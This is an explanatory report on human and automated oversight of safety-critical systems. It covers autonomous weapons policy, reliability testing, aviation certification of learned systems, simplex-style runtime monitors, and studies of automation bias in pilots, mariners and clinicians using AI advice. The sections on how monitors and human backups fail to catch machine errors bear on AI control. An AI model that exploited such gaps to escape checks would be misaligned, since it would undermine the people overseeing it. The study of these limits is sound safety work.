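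Trump's June order favours the Pentagon's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must use contracts to stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. A group of experts had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, and a review conference was scheduled for November. The group's drafts would ban weapons that cannot be used within the laws of war and would limit others by type of target, duration and area. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

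There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But its resolutions are not binding, and a treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the countries developing these weapons.

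### Should a person approve every strike?

People who favour a rule requiring human approval argue that a person can use information the machine lacks. The laws of war require attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, a judgment that depends on the circumstances of each strike. Supporters also argue that approval slows the strikes, when a software flaw could otherwise cause hundreds of bad ones before anyone notices, and that it makes a particular person answerable for each death.

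Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal strike. Commanders could waive the requirement, and urgent defence would be exempt. The designers of TCAS allow pilots about five seconds to start following an instruction, which is far too little time to find out whether the instruction is right.

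One argument against the rule is that saturation attacks leave little time for approval. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator has three seconds for each, and Hawley warns that people who insist on close control could be overwhelmed. An enemy may also jam the radio link that carries the approval. Approval does not reliably prevent mistakes either. People approved the shot at the Tornado. Task & Purpose reported that in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and nearly hit the other. According to Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training and cohesion, and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the ship.

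Much of this disagreement goes away once missile defences are separated from weapons used in planned strikes. Requiring a person to approve each shot at incoming missiles can cause more deaths than it prevents, so careful limits are the better form of control. A planned strike on a building or a person usually leaves time to check, and the main drawback of checking is fewer strikes. Approval should be compulsory for these strikes, and the person giving it should have enough time and information to be able to refuse. Attack drones that lose their radio link near the target are the hardest case, because they are not defensive and nobody can approve the final step.

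### Knight Capital and automatic trading halts

Share trading is a useful comparison only for its speed and for the failure of one US trading firm, Knight Capital, though it is not safety-critical in the way that air defence is. The firm's failure on 1 August 2012, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later described, shows what can happen without a tested way to stop.

1. Before that day, a technician had copied new software to seven of Knight's eight order servers and missed the last one.
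2. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, switched on an old function. This function could no longer tell when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling.
3. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. The firm did not treat such emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.
4. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven good servers. This made those servers run the old function as well.

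In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through such an incident.

US exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. These market-wide halts happened four times in March 2020.

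A market can safely pause for five minutes to give people time to think, but an air defence battery under attack cannot. Price limits would also have missed much of Knight's trading, since its orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks. The better protection is a limit inside the firm that blocks orders once its position grows too large. SEC rules already required brokers to have such controls in 2012, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking those rules.

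## What evidence would justify trusting a learned system with a safety-critical decision?

Setting limits in advance works only if engineers know what a machine will do within them. They can usually work this out for a defibrillator or a protection relay by reading its rules. A learned system has no such rules, because training produces its behaviour by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers. Regulators therefore need other evidence before letting it make a decision that could kill people.

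### How conventional automation earns approval

Aviation starts from a tolerable failure rate, which is less than about one per billion flight hours for each failure that could destroy an airliner. Regulators derived this figure from the record of earlier aircraft, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible failures this severe and divided that rate equally among them.

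Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets the target. They list the ways each part can fail, take failure rates from tests and service records, and work out which combinations are dangerous. If an aircraft needs only one of two sensors, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided the failures are independent. MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, had no such protection because one faulty sensor could activate it.

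Software does not wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate. An error is there from the start and causes a failure when a flight produces the inputs that expose it. Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, developers must therefore provide evidence of how they wrote and checked the program. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, they must document the requirements, link the software's behaviour to them and test that it meets each one. They also examine what happens when equipment fails or sensor data deteriorate. For the most critical software, the tests must run every line and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome.

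DO-178C has no method for converting the evidence it requires into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Nobody has shown by testing that conventional flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept the software because engineers can check each part against a written purpose, and because software developed this way has had a good record over several decades.

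### Why a learned system does not fit

"Recognise a runway in a camera image taken from five kilometres away in daylight" is a clear requirement for a whole software system, but no engineer can break it down into rules about pixels. Developers instead collect thousands of pictures of runways, which become part of the requirement. If none of the pictures includes snow, the developers have left out snowy runways without recording the omission.

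Engineers also learn much less from checking the code. A neural network's program consists mostly of short loops that multiply and add, and processing a single picture may run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers the program multiplies, and nobody can trace any one of those numbers to a requirement. A report published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, identifies this loss of traceability as a problem, along with unusual cases that testing misses.

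Conventional software can also fail on inputs its designers did not expect, but an engineer can usually predict its response from the code. A network trained on images of runways will give some answer for a wet motorway at dusk, and may give it with high confidence, but often the only practical way to find out what the answer will be is to run the network on that input.

Updates are also a problem, because retraining a network to fix one mistake can create others in cases it used to get right. Retraining may change most of the network's parameters at once, whereas engineers who change a conventional program can trace which functions the change affects and retest those. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early learned models in aircraft stay fixed after training and operate only under defined conditions.

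### What testing can show

Developers could try to avoid these problems by testing the finished system until its record speaks for itself. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

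To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a system must therefore run for about three billion hours without failing. One unit running continuously would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a century. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking, every software update restarts the count.

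*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), makes the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish such rates. Its target is stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait for a first failure would be about 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units tested together.

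They also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. They applied it to six programs from an earlier experiment. According to the trend, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli wrote about hand-written software, but this part of their argument depends only on the software's inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network. It matters more for a network because the other evidence for its safety is weaker.

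Simulation can shorten testing. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about three and a half years. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for systems that make few decisions. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of the testing time falls to 1.3 years. But someone has to know the right answer in every test, and the test inputs must resemble those in service. If a simulator leaves out the combination of fog and low sun that confuses a camera, billions of simulated hours will not reveal the fault.

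Testing can demonstrate less demanding reliability targets. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 units could complete in about four months. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* uses the words "relatively modest" for the reliability levels that developers can justify scientifically. Modest levels are enough for some decisions. Clinics can accept eye-screening software that misses 13% of cases if many patients would otherwise have no test, and a trial with 900 patients can measure an error rate that high.

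### Does a human backup close the gap?

Developers often propose to make up the difference with a person who checks the machine. If the system fails once in 10,000 uses and the person catches 90% of its failures, only one failure in 100,000 uses gets through. In general:

P(harm) = P(machine fails) × P(person misses it, given that the machine has failed)

Even if a backup catches 90% of the machine's failures, it only reduces the required testing by a factor of ten. A target of one failure per billion hours would still require the machine to run for 300 million hours without failing, which would take one unit about 34,000 years.

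The 90% catch rate must also hold for the failures that actually occur, and experiments suggest that people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. The catch rate also depends on the mix of failures. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in a million uses, and 90 of these failures are obvious and ten are subtle. The operator catches 89 of the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones, which is 90% overall, and misses ten. Developers then eliminate the obvious failures. The machine is now ten times as reliable, but the operator, who is as skilled as before, still catches only one of the ten subtle failures. The catch rate has fallen to 10%, and nine failures still get through.

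Multiplying the probability that the machine fails by the probability that the operator misses the failure is wrong when the same cause misleads both, because the two probabilities are then not independent. A frozen airspeed sensor misleads both the autopilot and the pilot who reads the same value on a display. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado judged it by a symbol that the computer had produced by mistake. If a fifth of a machine's failures come from data that the operator's display also relies on, and the operator has no other source, even a perfectly attentive operator can catch at most 80% of the failures.

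The best-known evidence on shared failures comes from software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program, written separately from the same specification, and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. Butler and Finelli report that several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Similarly, a blurred image may be hard for both a person and a learned system.

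Testing often fails to reveal that failures in different versions of a program are linked. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose the true rate of joint failure is once in ten million hours, some 300 times higher. A hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

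A person and a machine may share fewer weaknesses than two programs do. The AI in the ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study evidently caught some cancers that two radiologists missed, but the radiologists had read the scans without seeing the AI's results. Including a human backup in a safety calculation is justified when the person has a separate source of information and someone has measured how often the person catches realistic failures. Unless both conditions are met, a catch rate of 90% is only an assumption.

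### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Another approach is to limit what the learned system can do, so that its safety no longer depends on how it behaves. Computer scientist Lui Sha described a design of this kind in 2001. It has three parts:

- A learned controller, or some other complex one, runs the process in normal conditions.
- A backup controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
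- A monitor, also simple, checks whether the backup could still bring the process to safety. It hands control to the backup before that stops being true.

Suppose a learned system flies a drone that must not cross a boundary, and a monitor can switch control to a backup that brakes the drone. The drone travels at 20 metres per second, switching takes half a second, and the backup can slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second. The drone covers 10 metres during the switch and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so the monitor must start the switch at least 60 metres from the boundary. Engineers can check this calculation without knowing anything about the learned system.

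The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The monitor and backup can be approved in the conventional way, so this is the strongest option where it works. It works only if simple measurements can detect the danger and the backup can reach a safe state. A simple monitor can check distance, pressure or temperature, but it cannot tell whether a mammogram shows cancer. Like any protection system, the monitor needs its own sensors. A monitor that is too cautious will keep interrupting safe operation, and its users may want to switch it off.

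### Checking every answer in advance

For a few problems, engineers can compare every output of a network with a known right answer. This is possible for the collision avoidance system ACAS X because its designers store precomputed instructions in tables. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a much reduced version needs about four, but a current flight management computer may have only half a gigabyte of memory.

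Researchers have therefore tried to replace the tables with small neural networks, which reproduce most of the answers but get some wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on simplified versions of ACAS X. They ran the network on every situation in the table and stored the correct answers for those it got wrong. In use, the system checks these corrections first and runs the network only if none applies.

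In the version that tells aircraft to climb or descend, the network was right in 97.8% of about 36 million situations. The corrections covered the other 800,000 or so, and the whole system took up 223 megabytes. In the version that tells aircraft to turn, the network was right in 99.7% of situations, and the whole system took up less than five megabytes.

The guarantee holds only for the listed situations, and a real aircraft is usually somewhere between two of them. An earlier study checked whole regions between the listed situations, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues caution that tables for the full ACAS X would be about 30 times larger for airliners and more than 20,000 times larger for drones. Above all, the method requires someone to have the right answers already. It can compress a known policy safely, but it can't help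 with a task such as recognising runways, where developers use learning because they have no table of right answers.

Mathematical proof can provide some of the remaining evidence. The tool Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early networks for the drone version of ACAS X. However, its computing time grows exponentially with network size, and a later comparison found no complete tool that could handle large networks.

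### Restricted conditions, silent trials and staged release

When engineers cannot check every answer, they can reduce the number of situations the system meets. They define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may work, such as daylight, dry runways and a range of approach angles. This limits the conditions they have to test. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario, using test data that developers kept out of training. The restriction protects people only if something detects when conditions leave the domain, and a camera system that cannot recognise fog cannot be relied on to switch itself off when fog sets in.

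In a silent trial, the system runs on real inputs and engineers record its decisions, but operators don't see them and nobody acts on them. This tests the system on real faults and unusual cases at almost no risk. By the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 cases without a serious error put the error rate below about three in 10,000. But the trial cannot show how operators will respond to the system, or what happens after its decisions change the situation. If the system would have steered a ship left but the officer steered right, the trial doesn't show what would have happened after a left turn.

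Staged release can provide some of the missing evidence by letting the system act on a small scale first. Larger stages can rule out rarer errors. If Doctronic's physicians in Utah found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 for a group of drugs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A clean record with 1,000 patients at the next stage would lower that limit to 0.3%, which is still too high to rule out rare errors.

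### What the European aviation regulator proposes

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is trying to turn such evidence into rules. It sorts AI by the user's role. The descriptions below come from a September conference paper by EASA (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None directly |
| 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
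| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations by itself | Limited or no intervention in real time |

The levels describe who decides, and a higher level does not always mean higher risk. A Level 1 tool that gives a pilot bad advice near the ground may do more harm than a Level 3 system that inspects an empty runway. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

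The core of its approach is learning assurance, which extends the old discipline of requirements and checks to data and training. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W because it adds a second cycle for learning:

1. Developers define what the system must do and in which conditions.
2. They collect and label data, and check that the data are complete and representative.
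3. They choose a type of model and the measures by which they will judge it.
4. They train the model and verify it on separate data, including how it handles small disturbances.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
6. They test the whole system against the original requirements.

These proposals had not become final rules by September 2026. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), it covers Levels 1 and 2 and links aviation to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

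In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its technical guidance that adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments were due by 12 August.

EASA has applied its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that one of these projects, a system for detecting other aircraft, could be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper does not mention an approval.

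Critics mostly accept the approach but doubt that developers can carry it out. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes the operational design domain central without explaining how to define one. They offer a standard table for defining it. The table makes definitions easier to compare, but developers still have to think of the conditions that belong in it.

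Covering the domain is harder still. EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking each one. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that this becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. If each quantity is divided into ten bands, five quantities give 100,000 boxes and 20 give 10²⁰. A camera image has millions of pixels. EASA has funded research into methods for checking that data are complete and representative. These methods can help developers find gaps but cannot prove that none remain.

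There is also little evidence so far for the most critical uses. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted learned systems, such as a classifier of runway signs, into existing approval processes up to the third most demanding of aviation's five software levels. For the two higher levels, they consider standard methods insufficient. Learning assurance also lacks the service record that supports DO-178C. EASA responds by asking for evidence in proportion to the risk and for continued monitoring after approval, so that a record can build up in less dangerous uses first. This is reasonable, but a good record for a tool that advises pilots is weak evidence for the safety of a system that acts without them.

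EASA warns in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. At Level 3, nobody may be present to fill that role, so the safety case has to rest on the machine and its monitors.

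## How well do people monitor a machine that is nearly always right?

A safety case that relies on an operator to catch a machine's failures assumes that the operator is watching and will act on what they see. Psychologists have found three effects that weaken this assumption.

- Vigilance declines over time when people watch for rare signals, whether or not they are supervising a machine.
- Complacency is checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. It usually appears when people have other work to do.
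- Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence. An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine failed to report, and a commission error by acting on its wrong advice.

The effects overlap, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a rest break may restore vigilance, but a well-rested operator can still follow bad advice.

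Researchers have known about the decline in vigilance since the 1940s, when radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more targets the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that. Later studies have found similar declines in simulated train driving, industrial process control and the detection of cyber attacks.

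### Experiments on complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. They had 40 volunteers fly a simple computer simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, the volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults, leaving the volunteers to deal with any it missed. For some volunteers, the routine always caught the same share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

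After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. Overall, they caught about a third of the failures, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. But when volunteers in a second experiment only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that people can monitor such a machine but stop when other tasks compete for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, also links complacency to doing several tasks at once.

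Even the more reliable routine missed about two faults every ten minutes, whereas a pilot or plant operator may go years without a serious failure. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how often professionals would miss one.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a study of automation bias that used a similar simulation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students steered with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

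| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance but made them far worse at handling its failures. They missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none. An average across all events can make people look like an effective backup even if they seldom succeed when the machine fails.

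The students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes later, the cable from its GPS antenna came apart. The following night the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

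According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US accident report, the ship's GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without correcting for wind and current. The wind and current pushed the ship off course by an average of only about half a nautical mile an hour, but for more than 33 hours.

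The officers had several protections against such an error, and all of them failed.

- The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total and then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR". It was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected an external alarm.
- The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for this.
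- A louder alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. Both now used the same heading and speed, so they always agreed.
- The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the position from the same GPS receiver.
- The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

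The ship had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems that evening and found them about a mile apart. But the NTSB found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two.

On the last evening, the officers also had evidence from outside the ship.

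| Time on 10 June | Evidence | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A radar target appeared where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | Assumed it was that buoy, although glare kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | Acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
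| By 21:45 | The second buoy did not appear | Told the ship's master that he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | Had switched to manual steering about five minutes earlier, when the ship suddenly veered |

The second officer later said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He treated the machine's output as his own observation. His false report misled the master, who was asking about the buoys to check the ship's progress.

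The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It listed their overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training by the cruise line, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the evidence. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, so the officers may have thought they no longer needed a second source of position. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked without fault.

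### When AI gives clinicians wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. For each one, they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

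| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so some of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. A 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues avoids this problem because it also measured how clinicians did without AI. The trial gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. They diagnosed 73% correctly without AI, and systematically biased AI advice lowered this by about 11 percentage points. As *AI Consilium* (2026) notes, showing clinicians images that explained the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

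Newer studies use language models, whose fluent answers may be more persuasive than a simple grade. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in the use of AI that taught them to evaluate language models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

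Among the 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those cases account for the whole difference, scores on them were about 28 points lower. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

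Both groups of physicians in the trial had ChatGPT's advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research, wrongly describes the 14-point drop as relative to unassisted physicians. The trial shows that the quality of advice matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

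In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an answer from a language model called CORA with its cited sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. Everyone answered first without CORA and then with it, so this was not a randomised trial.

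Overall, CORA raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not fully explain the difference, because a wrong answer that seems well supported may also be more plausible in other ways.

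In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. In 29 assessments, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled them, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

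The pathologists' 7% can't be compared directly with the dermatology results, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. By that measure, wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 17 of the dermatology study's 736 decisions, or about 2%. Those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions where this could have happened. A hospital needs the first kind of figure to estimate total harm and the second to judge how well clinicians work as a backup.

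These clinicians all worked on test cases, so no patient depended on their answers. The researchers also included far more errors than a hospital would knowingly accept, which could make participants either more suspicious or more likely to miss one. Newer language models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but that also gives clinicians less reason to look for them.

### Do expertise, warnings or training protect people?

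Expertise offers some protection. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. However, the 2010 review found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Some research on pilots has found more omission errors among experienced ones.

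Studies with paid online participants may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested people with relevant expertise on realistic tasks. Among the nine, the studies that met those conditions found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest, several of which asked online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These differences are a good reason not to apply the highest error rates to professionals, although the clinical studies show that professionals are also susceptible.

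Simple warnings seem to do little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flying task, alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. This may be because people can check an instruction they are given, but without one they have no cue for when or where to look.

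A second person did not help either, as pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, although the "co-pilots" were also doing multiplication problems. This suggests that two people who depend on the same aid will not necessarily catch more errors than one. Because the participants were students, it does not show that a second airline pilot is useless.

Holding people responsible is not enough to make them monitor automation well. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel more accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, so investigators should be cautious when operators say after an accident that they checked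 other instruments.

Physicians in the Pakistan trial were still swayed by bad advice after 20 hours of AI training. Because all of them had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, so a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

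### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Some operators also respond too little to machines, especially to alarms. This can be sensible even when the detector seems very accurate on paper.

Suppose that a detector catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without one. The event is present in one case in 10,000. Among a million cases, there are 100 real events, and the detector catches 99. It also gives 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 cases. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore:

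P(event | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

Most alarms are false because the event is so rare. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Parasuraman and Riley pointed out in *Humans and Automation* that designers often overlook how rare an event is when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

With about 100 false alarms for each real one, responding to such alarms is worthwhile only if catching the real one prevents a loss more than about 100 times greater than the loss from each response. A nurse can justify spending a minute to check a patient whose life may be at risk. But if the response is to shut down a refinery for a day, catching the real one would have to prevent a loss worth more than about 100 days of production.

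In experiments by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This is dangerous because a real alarm looks just like the false ones, as it did to the operator of a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine who had grown used to harmless malfunctions.

The detector's silence is far more reliable than its alarms. It stays silent in 989,902 of the million cases, and only one of these contains a real event. An operator who never checks a silent detector will almost always be right. This helps explain omission errors, because experience gives the operator almost no reason to check.

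### Is "complacency" a fair description?

Critics of the term "complacency" argue that it blames operators for dividing their attention sensibly. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that nobody can watch everything at once, so even an operator with a perfect strategy will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers must work out how often the operator should have checked, then show that the operator checked less often.

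A simple model makes his point clearer. Suppose that each check takes *c* minutes and that failures occur at a rate of λ per hour. An operator who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* minutes per hour on checking and finds a failure after *T*/2 hours on average. If each hour of undetected failure does as much harm as losing *h* minutes of the operator's time, the total cost per hour is:

c / T + λhT / 2

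The expected loss is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2c / λh). With a one-minute check, one failure per 1,000 hours and an *h* of 2,000, the best interval is one hour. If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to ten hours. The operator is right to check less often, even though the average failure then goes unnoticed for five hours instead of 30 minutes.

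Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different objection in 2004, arguing that terms such as complacency relabel an accident while seeming to explain it. If the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that it missed something, complacency can't also explain why it missed it. Alberdi (2009) adds that terms like "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

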